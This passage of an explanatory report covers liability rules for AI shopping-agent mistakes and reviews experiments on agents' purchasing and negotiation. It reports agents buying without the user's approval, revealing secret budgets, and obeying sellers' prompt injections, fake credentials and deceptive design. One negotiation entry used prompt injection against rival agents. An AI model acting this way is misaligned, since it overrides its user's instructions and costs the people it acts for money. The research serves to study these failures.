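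The Treasury is more definite about strong customer authentication. It has committed to revoking the statutory provisions on it so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can write rules based on outcomes. Such a rule could let a user authenticate a spending limit once instead of authenticating every purchase. The law firm A&O Shearman says core consumer protections would remain in statute while technical requirements moved to the FCA.

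The consultation closed on 6 October 2026. The government would make any changes through secondary legislation, which ministers can pass more quickly than an Act of Parliament. For now, the 2017 regulations apply. The EU has provisionally agreed on new payment laws, but its current directive still applies.

### Chargebacks and Visa's rule on agents

A card user can also ask their bank for a chargeback. The bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which normally takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence. *The Next AI Frontier*, a 2025 analysis by Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that banks generally refund unauthorised payments first, then pass the loss to the seller unless the seller proves that the cardholder authorised the purchase. The statutory limits on a cardholder's liability therefore don't determine who finally pays.

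Sellers will find it harder to produce that proof when an agent placed the order. The law firm expects sellers to respond by using their existing anti-fraud tools to block agents.

The available grounds for a chargeback don't cover the shoe purchase. Under Visa's *Other Fraud*, a guide for merchants, a cardholder can dispute an online transaction as fraud on the ground that they "did not authorize or participate in" it, but a user who sent an agent shopping did participate. The user can't claim that the goods were missing or misdescribed either, because the seller delivered the shoes it had advertised. TinyFish found no dispute code for agents in the public guides of Visa or Mastercard, and no field for recording what the user had told the agent to do.

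Visa has instead addressed responsibility in its rules for agent platforms. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. The provisions are in section 4.1.23 of the October 2026 edition of Visa's rulebook. As quoted by TinyFish, they make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". TinyFish says the rules also require identity verification, payment instructions defined by the cardholder, and the cardholder's acknowledgement of responsibility, in addition to the 120-day order confirmations.

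Applied literally, this makes the user liable for the $189, as if they had typed in the order. It could also weaken Visa's "zero liability" promise, which gives cardholders more protection against unauthorised transactions than the law requires. If the agent's purchase counts as the cardholder's own, it is authorised and the promise doesn't cover it.

Visa can defend the rule because without it, a user could let an agent shop, keep what they liked and disown the rest, leaving sellers with the cost. Requiring defined instructions should also produce better evidence of what the user wanted. But as far as the published descriptions show, the rule doesn't make the provider pay when the agent ignores those instructions.

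### American Express's promise to pay for agents' errors

American Express, by contrast, announced on 14 April that it would protect customers from erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Its *The next generation of commerce* lists purchases that depart from what the cardholder had approved among the errors eligible for Agent Purchase Protection. The protection covers the full price plus other reasonable charges that the error caused directly.

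The user would recover the $189 if they had approved a $150 maximum, used a registered agent and paid with an eligible American Express credit card. They would first have to try to return the shoes if possible, though the "final sale" condition may prevent a return. The debit card in the example would not qualify.

The conditions exclude many other mistakes. American Express must receive the user's authenticated purchase intent from the agent, so a limit the agent never passed on might not count. It may also reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A user who asked for "good shoes for bad knees" could have trouble claiming for shoes that hurt. The user who overpaid for the used laptop would get nothing, because the agent stayed within its limit.

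American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow, and it can change those terms at any time. The protection requires agents to be registered, but the launch materials did not yet include specifications for registering them. Customers should therefore check that the protection is available before relying on it.

This approach helps users because they only have to show that the purchase differed from what they approved, without having to settle whether the agent was authorised. They can also still use the normal dispute process.

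### Rights that a contract cannot remove

Visa's rule can't override payment law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act, and the Regulation E commentary bars agreements that make consumers pay more for an unauthorised payment than the regulation allows. The Truth in Lending Act similarly caps what a cardholder can owe. UK and EU law generally stop banks from contracting out of the refund rules to a consumer's disadvantage. All these laws allow contracts to give consumers more protection, as American Express promises to do.

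If a thief steals a token from a Visa cardholder's agent, the statutory limits on the cardholder's liability apply whatever the cardholder has acknowledged. The cardholder's protection is less certain when the agent overspends. The right to a refund can't be waived, but it depends on whether someone had authority to pay, and a contract can help establish that. A cardholder who has acknowledged responsibility for everything an agent does has given the bank good evidence that the agent had authority. A court might disregard a broad acknowledgement in small print, especially if the cardholder had also set a $150 limit in the same app, but the cardholder would have to go to court to find out.

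The agent's choice of payment method can also affect the user's rights. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for lower fees may avoid the card networks and pay with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. These payments may not allow chargebacks, and it is unclear whether Regulation E covers them. If an agent saved $3 on the shoes this way, its user could lose the chance to recover $186. Users could avoid this by restricting the agent to payment methods with refund rights, if the provider lets them.

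### Proposals for reform

The Consumer Bankers Association based its white paper on a two-day symposium in the autumn of 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Several participants wanted to leave the law alone for now, and only a small minority favoured legislation. In the paper, the association calls immediate changes to the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests that private network rules could address many of the issues. Banks help shape these rules and would probably prefer them to a law requiring banks to refund customers for agents' mistakes.

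Participants also discussed:

- state licences for agent providers, backed by bonds that could compensate users;
- a procedure for disputing an agent's decision, modelled on the one for errors in credit reports;
- a ban on kickbacks from sellers, similar to the one for mortgage-related services;
- certification of agents as a condition of using the major payment networks.

Licensing is the only one of these that would set money aside for users, but it is expensive. According to the paper, obtaining money transmission licences in 49 states can take two years or more and cost more than $1 million. Large providers could easily afford that, but a start-up with a more careful agent might not be able to. A dispute procedure would give users the evidence behind a bad purchase, but one modelled on credit-report disputes would take weeks, and few users would spend that long disputing a $39 overspend.

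Others want providers to bear the loss directly. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney took this position at a banking conference in November. It is the simplest solution for a user who set a clear limit. Providers would object that vague requests cause some overspending, and that if they had to compensate every disappointed user, they would either charge more or ask users to confirm everything.

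### Who has a reason to prevent the mistake

Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. When an agent overspends, that is usually the agent's provider, which can use ordinary software to check the price against the user's spending limit before paying. The bank and the seller may never see the limit, and the user may not be present when the agent pays.

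Suppose 1 purchase in 200 goes over the user's spending limit, by $40 on average. The expected loss is 20 cents per purchase. If a check costs 5 cents per purchase and catches half of the overspends, it prevents 10 cents of that loss. A provider that bears the loss will add the check, because it saves a net 5 cents per purchase. If users bear the loss, the provider pays the 5 cents and gains nothing except perhaps a better reputation. It may even lose commission, since more expensive purchases earn it more. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the check costs less than the losses it prevents.

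In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands customers had to prove that the bank was. According to Anderson, banks in those three countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

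If sellers bore the loss, they would have a reason to describe their products accurately to agents, but many would refuse to sell to agents because they can't check a user's hidden limit. If banks bore it, they would decline more of the agents' payments or, more usefully, demand to see the user's limit before approving them. If users bore it, they would set clearer limits and read confirmation screens more carefully, but they can't repair a model that misreads prices.

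Users who always get a full refund have less reason to write clear instructions, and some will falsely claim that the agent misunderstood them. Making users bear a small fixed amount of the loss, like the £35 in UK law, would discourage some of this without ruining anyone. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that shifting liability would produce the right behaviour. Their doubt is most reasonable for small providers, which could go out of business before paying.

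Who bears a loss could depend on what caused it. The agent's provider could pay when the agent breaks a recorded limit, the seller when it misleads the agent, and the bank when it accepts a stolen credential without proper checks. The user would bear losses caused by a vague instruction. The bank could refund the user first and then recover the money, as it already does from sellers through chargebacks, so that the user wouldn't have to work out who was at fault. But the chargeback system has no standard way to recover money from an agent provider, so a card network would have to add one to its rules or a legislature would have to require it.

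## What experiments show about agents that choose products

The rules on losses matter more if agents often buy badly. A receipt rarely shows why an agent picked one pair of shoes over another, so researchers build mock shops in which they control every price, label and position on the page, then record what agents buy. These experiments test whether agents overspend or buy the wrong item, meaning one that doesn't meet the request or is plainly worse than another on offer. They also test whether things of no value to the user, such as a product's place on the page, bias an agent's choice, and whether agents follow instructions planted by sellers or believe sellers' false claims.

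### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) that displays eight products in two rows of four, using listings copied from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person, then adds one item to the cart. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning.

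Records from an ordinary shop wouldn't show why an agent chose a product. If an agent usually buys the product at the top left, the position may be the reason, but the shop may also put its best products there. The researchers therefore made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned "Sponsored" labels, low-stock warnings and an "Overall Pick" badge, which marks a product the shop recommends. Because the badge was assigned at random, products with it were on average no better or cheaper than products without it, so if agents bought them more often, the badge was the cause.

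The researchers estimated the size of each effect with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score U, and the probability of buying a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all eight. A badge that adds b to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds of being bought by e^b. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" added 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.67. If the agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, the badge raises the odds from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.741, which is a probability of 42.6%. The random assignment shows that the badge caused a rise, but the exact figure also depends on how well the formula fits the agent's behaviour.

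The table applies the same calculation to other changes, always starting from a product with a 10% chance of being the agent's choice.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

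The harm in the last row is biased choice, since being higher on the page doesn't make a product better. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller that moved to the top row of the page could in theory more than double its price and sell as often as before, although such an increase goes beyond most of the prices in the experiment.

All three models were less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored. This may not provide much protection against advertising, because advertisers usually pay for a better position too, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the position matters much more than the label. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have about a 25% chance in a sponsored spot in the top row.

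Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, like the feed a shop might offer to agents. The best position varied by model. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle ones. The best position could also change when a model was updated. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the released version favoured the top. The two versions also differed in which office lamp they bought most often, although the lamps on sale were the same.

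### Choices with one right answer

It is hard to say that an agent chose wrongly when products differ in many ways, so Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a single right answer. In one, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest listing in 63.7% of trials, GPT-4o in 25.8%, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. With a 10% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 still missed it in 32.5% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Agents that missed the cheapest listing overspent, though usually by small amounts.

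Small differences in quality led to more mistakes. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o chose the wrong item in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. Some of the models' explanations did not mention the difference. In others, the model noted the better offer but dismissed it as a display error or preferred the "standard" price.

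The models were much better at following explicit instructions. When the request included a budget, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed, in 4.0% of trials.

### Sellers who write for agents

A seller can use an AI model to find out what leads agents to choose a product. In another mock-shop experiment, GPT-4.1 acted for one seller in each category. It received the page, the product's features and the competitors' sales, and rewrote the product's title with instructions not to invent anything. The researchers then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it.

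The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About a quarter of the rewrites made a statistically significant difference, and some of those gains were large. One mousepad's new title moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward and added "Large", which the seller's agent had recommended mentioning "if true". Its share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 points although the mousepad itself hadn't changed, so this too is biased choice. The rise with Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 2 points and could have been chance.

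Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase such wording can offset. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested the full set of sentences on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. For each of six sentences, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to offset these sentences ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to $32.10 on a $150 pair of shoes.

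One of the most valuable sentences was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against a rival product's statement that 1 in 10 buyers returned it. Both sentences give the same information, so an agent that pays more for the first is overspending. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is harder to judge because, if it is true, popularity may be a reasonable sign of quality.

### A market with agents on both sides

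*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project based mainly at Microsoft, gave agents to sellers as well as customers, whereas the mock shop only displayed products on a page. The simulated customers wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches a directory and messages businesses. The businesses' agents reply with text or with an order proposal listing items and prices, and the customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying.

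The researchers measured how well each customer did with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the customer gets every item and amenity they asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and a meal that costs $11 on average, so the value is $22. If the agent finds both for $9, the customer gains $13. If it pays $8 at a restaurant with no outdoor tables, the customer loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers. The formula gives no credit for a partial match, although most people would still get something out of a meal indoors.

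When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, and they often bought the wrong item. The AI AGENT Act would let users send agents to more shops, but this helps only if the agents can choose well from a longer list.

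The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they did so 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. This bias rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of lowering their prices. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats such order effects as something a model must overcome before its preferences are meaningful.

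A bias in one setting may not appear in another. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the left-hand column of the mock shop, but chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in the marketplace's search results.

To test whether agents would obey sellers, the researchers let some businesses use fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically sent the manipulative business less than a third of the payments it could have received, though Gemini was more vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, businesses that used prompt injection often received 100% of the payments.

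### Shops designed to mislead or steer

Deceptive design can fool agents as well as people. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the deceptive design worked on GPT-4o in 78.5% of attempts, on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75.6% and on GPT-5 in 70.8%. The lowest rate among the agents was 59.6%, for OpenAI's o3, which ran in different agent software. Deceptive design worked on people 31% of the time. When the researchers removed the deceptive elements, the agents completed nearly every task without the unwanted result, which shows that the design had caused it. The harms included overspending on unwanted extras and giving away personal data.

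Explaining deceptive design to the agents reduced its success by an average of 12%. Having a second model check each page for deceptive design reduced its success by 28.6%.

More capable models sometimes did worse. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, deceptive design succeeded 38.5% of the time with the smallest model and 73.7% with the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before it encountered the deceptive design. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), however, found in its own tests that larger models were more faithful to the user.

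A shop can steer an agent without lying to it. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents tasks in which one product was best on everything the user had asked for. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with the same products and prices that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored positions, biased rankings, fees that appear late and preselected extras. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version with sales techniques.

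Newer models did much better. In the general store, with all eight techniques on and reasoning set low, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%, which rose to 90% with more reasoning. Sponsored positions were the most effective technique, and on their own they cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 100% to 63.3% at low reasoning.

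In a large catalogue, even the strongest model could be steered away from the best product. With 2,112 products to choose from, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning bought the best one in 90% of attempts in the neutral version. In the steered version it failed all 50 times, because it always stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable but worse product. A user would probably never learn that a better one was on page 40.

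These figures show that a shop can admit an agent and still largely decide what it buys. They don't measure how often agents choose wrongly in real shops, because the researchers never let the marketplace promote the best product, and a real shop sometimes would.

### Spending limits and repeat charges

Mistakes like the $189 pair of shoes seem unusual, at least when the agent can see both the price and the limit. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, short product descriptions along with the user's spending limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, the models bought the product in only 0.4% of cases.

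Overspending is more common when the agent has to work out the total. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on filling baskets and using coupons. When requests set a maximum budget, 85% of answers stayed within it. Only 49% came close enough to the target when the request said "around" a certain amount, mostly because the agents spent too little. They seem to have read "around $150" as "at most $150", which is a safer mistake than overspending.

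In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the checkout total to 120% of the correct amount, so a $150 pair of shoes would cost $180. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners, but it consistently failed to detect the inflated total, even when instructed to check the sum and stop if it was wrong.

The most recent models have improved a great deal. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) had 12 models buy financial data with real money (a stablecoin) from simulated sellers who were sometimes dishonest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and never overspent. Across all 12 models, however, agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment for something they had already bought, and they accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's own list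 price.

A model's brand is a poor guide to its behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed 2. A user whose provider switches to a cheaper model could lose most of this protection without noticing. The test has some weaknesses. Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company runs the gateway through which the models operated.

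### Buying without permission

An agent can stay within the limit and still buy something the user would have wanted to approve first. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to act as shoppers and decide, in each case, whether the agent should refuse, ask or buy. When the person chose refuse or ask, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought anyway in 39% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 51% and Qwen3-Next-80B in 87%. Giving the models a short list of that person's rules reduced the figures to 20%, 17% and 48%.

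The user's wording strongly affected whether the models bought final-sale items. Under the most cautious instruction, to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, the models held back from 92% of final-sale clothing purchases. Under the most permissive, which amounted to "just buy the best match", they held back from only 17%. A user who tells an agent to just buy something may not realise that this also makes the agent more willing to buy items that can't be returned.

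The 15 people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, often disagreed with one another, so the percentages are rough and no default setting would suit everyone. Even when the product suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, most of the judgements were against letting the agent buy it without asking.

### Which weaknesses remain

The best evidence of progress comes from running old and new models through the same test, as Allouah et al. and Li et al. did. When the newer models were run only on a newer test, part of the improvement may be due to an easier task.

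| Weakness | Harm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the cheapest of several identical products | Overspending | Shrank during 2025; no known retest on current models |
| Favouring certain positions on the page | Biased choice | Persisted in GPT-5.6 Sol, especially in a large catalogue |
| Taking the first offer | Biased choice | No known rerun of the marketplace on current models |
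| Obeying prompt injections and believing fake credentials | Obedience to the seller | Much weaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in GPT-4o; no known rerun of the marketplace since |
| Missing a false total at the checkout | Overspending | Persisted in GPT-5.1; no known retest on current models |
| Exceeding a clearly displayed limit | Overspending | Almost gone |
| Paying twice for the same thing | Overspending | Absent from the best current models; persists in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

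### What a mock shop leaves out

Most of these experiments involved no real money, and the payments in the *Agent Money Benchmark* were tiny, with a budget of 2.4 cents for one task. This may matter less than in an experiment on people, because a model has no money of its own to lose. But real money changes how everyone else behaves. Banks block suspicious payments, users check their statements, and criminals put more effort into an attack that might earn them thousands of dollars.

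A mock purchase also ends at the checkout, so every mistake counts the same in the failure rates. With real purchases, a buyer can often return the wrong shoes for the price of postage but cannot recover the money spent on a non-refundable hotel booking. An agent that made more mistakes but bought only returnable goods could cost its user less than a more accurate one that ignored return terms.

Dishonest sellers are probably rarer in real markets than in these tests, because real sellers usually have a reputation to protect, and those who lie to agents risk bad reviews, chargebacks and removal from the platform. Reputation does little to deter scammers who plan to close a fake shop within a week.

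Real sellers also adapt, which could make matters worse over time. In the first mock shop, only one seller at a time rewrote its title, and the businesses in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier sales. In *Toolflation* (2026), sellers' agents could revise their descriptions of software tools over several rounds, and the buyers were coding agents running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the markets for Instagram tools, the original descriptions contained almost no unsupported claims. By the last round, one of the seller models made an average of one unsupported claim for every two descriptions it wrote. If every seller does this, their gains may cancel out, but buyers are left with less reliable descriptions.

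Sellers could adapt their prices too. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a description of its user, such as a consultant who often flies, but no budget. The agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent, and another model then estimated from the conversation how much the user would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure and were off by $48 on average over a range of $50 to $500. Experiments in mock shops that show every agent the same prices can't measure the overspending this could cause.

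*SusBench* (2025) inserted deceptive designs into 55 live websites, which are messier than a mock shop and closer to what an agent would meet in practice.

Finally, most of these experiments tested a model in fairly basic agent software, while people use finished products with extra safeguards. The software can matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues wrote software that made the agent work out exactly what the user wanted before browsing and check its choice before paying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large steered catalogue from 0% to 80%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, reached only 4.2% in the general store with the same software, so good safeguards aren't enough if the model is too weak to use them.

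## What experiments show about agents that negotiate

A shopper can check an agent's choice of product by looking at the alternatives, but can't check whether it negotiated the best possible price, because the seller never reveals the lowest price it would have accepted. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting both sides' price limits themselves.

### Bargaining terms and a $30 example

A reservation price is the worst price a party would still accept. Suppose a seller will take $120 or more for a pair of running shoes and a buyer will pay at most $150. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $30 between the two limits is the surplus, the total gain from the deal, and the agents bargain over how to divide it. At $135 each side gains $15, while at $147 the buyer gains $3 and the seller $27. If the agents fail to agree, neither side gains anything.

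The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. If an item is worth $150 to the buyer, an agent that holds out for a price of $125 gains $25 per deal, but it averages $12.50 per negotiation if half the sellers walk away. An agent that settles for $135 gains $15 per deal and averages $13.50 per negotiation if it closes 90% of them.

Negotiating over more than the price can increase the surplus. If slower delivery saves the seller $10 and costs the buyer only $2 in inconvenience, agreeing to it raises the surplus from $30 to $38.

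### The price of a weaker agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 81 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products at five budgets.

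One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. These prices give budgets of $32,394 (120% of retail), $26,995, $24,296 (halfway between retail and cost), $21,596 and $17,277 (80% of cost). The lowest budget is below cost, so no price would benefit both sides and the agents should walk away. GPT-4o extracted the latest price from each round and judged whether the buyer had accepted. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without an answer counted as a failure.

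The main measure was the discount as a share of the retail price:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

A Camry sold for $25,000 would score 7.4%. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, which closed many deals at low margins. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed too few sales to benefit from it.

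The researchers estimated what a weak agent costs its user by first using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a baseline, then replacing one side with a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, and sellers with one received 6.9% to 14.1% less. A 2.1% difference on the Camry would be about $570. But the average price in this comparison was $1.42 million, so the percentages mostly reflect houses and may not hold for cheaper products such as shoes.

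The agents also broke their instructions. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which each model bought above its budget or sold below cost.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
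| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

All the overspending happened at the three budgets below the retail price, where Qwen2.5-7B must have broken its limit in about a fifth of negotiations. Users with the least money therefore faced the greatest risk of overspending.

When users set generous budgets, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. Often the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, and the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions not to. The seller's agent then quoted a price close to that figure. Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets, but part of that gap exists because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount.

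Some negotiations stalled because the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum. This happened most often with weak models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

All nine models are old by late 2026, and the researchers deliberately used simple instructions, so current products probably make fewer of these mistakes. But better models don't remove the gap between strong and weak agents, because sellers can upgrade too.

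### Giving away a limit without stating it

Alavi and Nozari found that a seller could estimate what a user would pay from the buying agent's conversation alone. They ran 360 of these conversations about headphones in which the agent received a description of the user, with descriptions ranging from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. In another 360, the agent instead received the user's maximum price and a strict instruction to keep it secret. The shop stocked five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99.

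With a secret figure, the estimate rose by $0.21 for each extra dollar the user would pay, compared with $1.00 when the agent had a description. For users with a $500 maximum, the average estimate was $222 with the secret figure and $510 with the description.

When the researchers deleted jobs, hobbies, possessions and other personal details from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The estimating model could infer what a buyer could afford from how the agent shopped, without being told, for example, that the buyer was a student. An agent acting for the student deliberated over a $40 price difference, while one acting for the audiophile asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $399.99. The researchers call this role coherence, meaning that an agent that represents someone faithfully behaves as that person would, and so reveals what they can afford.

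The study is limited because the researchers invented the users and assigned their "true" maximum prices. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the estimates may partly reflect stereotypes shared across those roles. Three descriptions of a buyer with a $300 maximum produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The seller did not use the estimates to raise prices, so the study measures how much a seller could learn but not how much a user would lose.

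It still weakens any protection that relies on hiding the user's limit from the seller. The researchers suggest having an intermediary turn the description into a generic query before it reaches the seller, varying the description between sessions, or pooling many users' requests. A user could also give the agent a price and few personal details, but the agent would then have less information for choosing which headphones to buy.

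### A competition among 253 negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, varied the instructions given to agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In a competition led from MIT, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote the instructions. Every agent negotiated against every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, which produced about 120,000 negotiations.

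Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in the lease and job negotiations this earned them more points overall. In the deals they made, though, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. Entrants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance directly, in small steps, which would help isolate their effects.

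The best all-round entry had its agent work out its priorities, acceptable price range, walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted before bargaining. It also had safeguards to keep this analysis from opponents. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won. Its opponents were among the most satisfied.

The entry that won the most for itself cheated by sending messages with a prompt injection that made opposing agents reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated it in the bottom 4%, and because their ratings counted towards the score, it lost the overall prize. A shop that never expects to see the customer again has less to lose from such tactics. The entry's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation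 to large corporations.

### Agents that sell to real people

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss for about a month in 2025. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks available online for $15.

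Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers a second phase, reports much better results with newer models, better tools and another agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The manager probably contributed little, since it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Requiring the shop's agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

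People could still manipulate the agent on purpose. Anthropic handed it over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave in business like a friend who wants to be nice. This tendency lost the shop money, and a buyer's agent that shared it would lose its user's money. Despite these weaknesses, AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

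### Agents that trade with each other for real people

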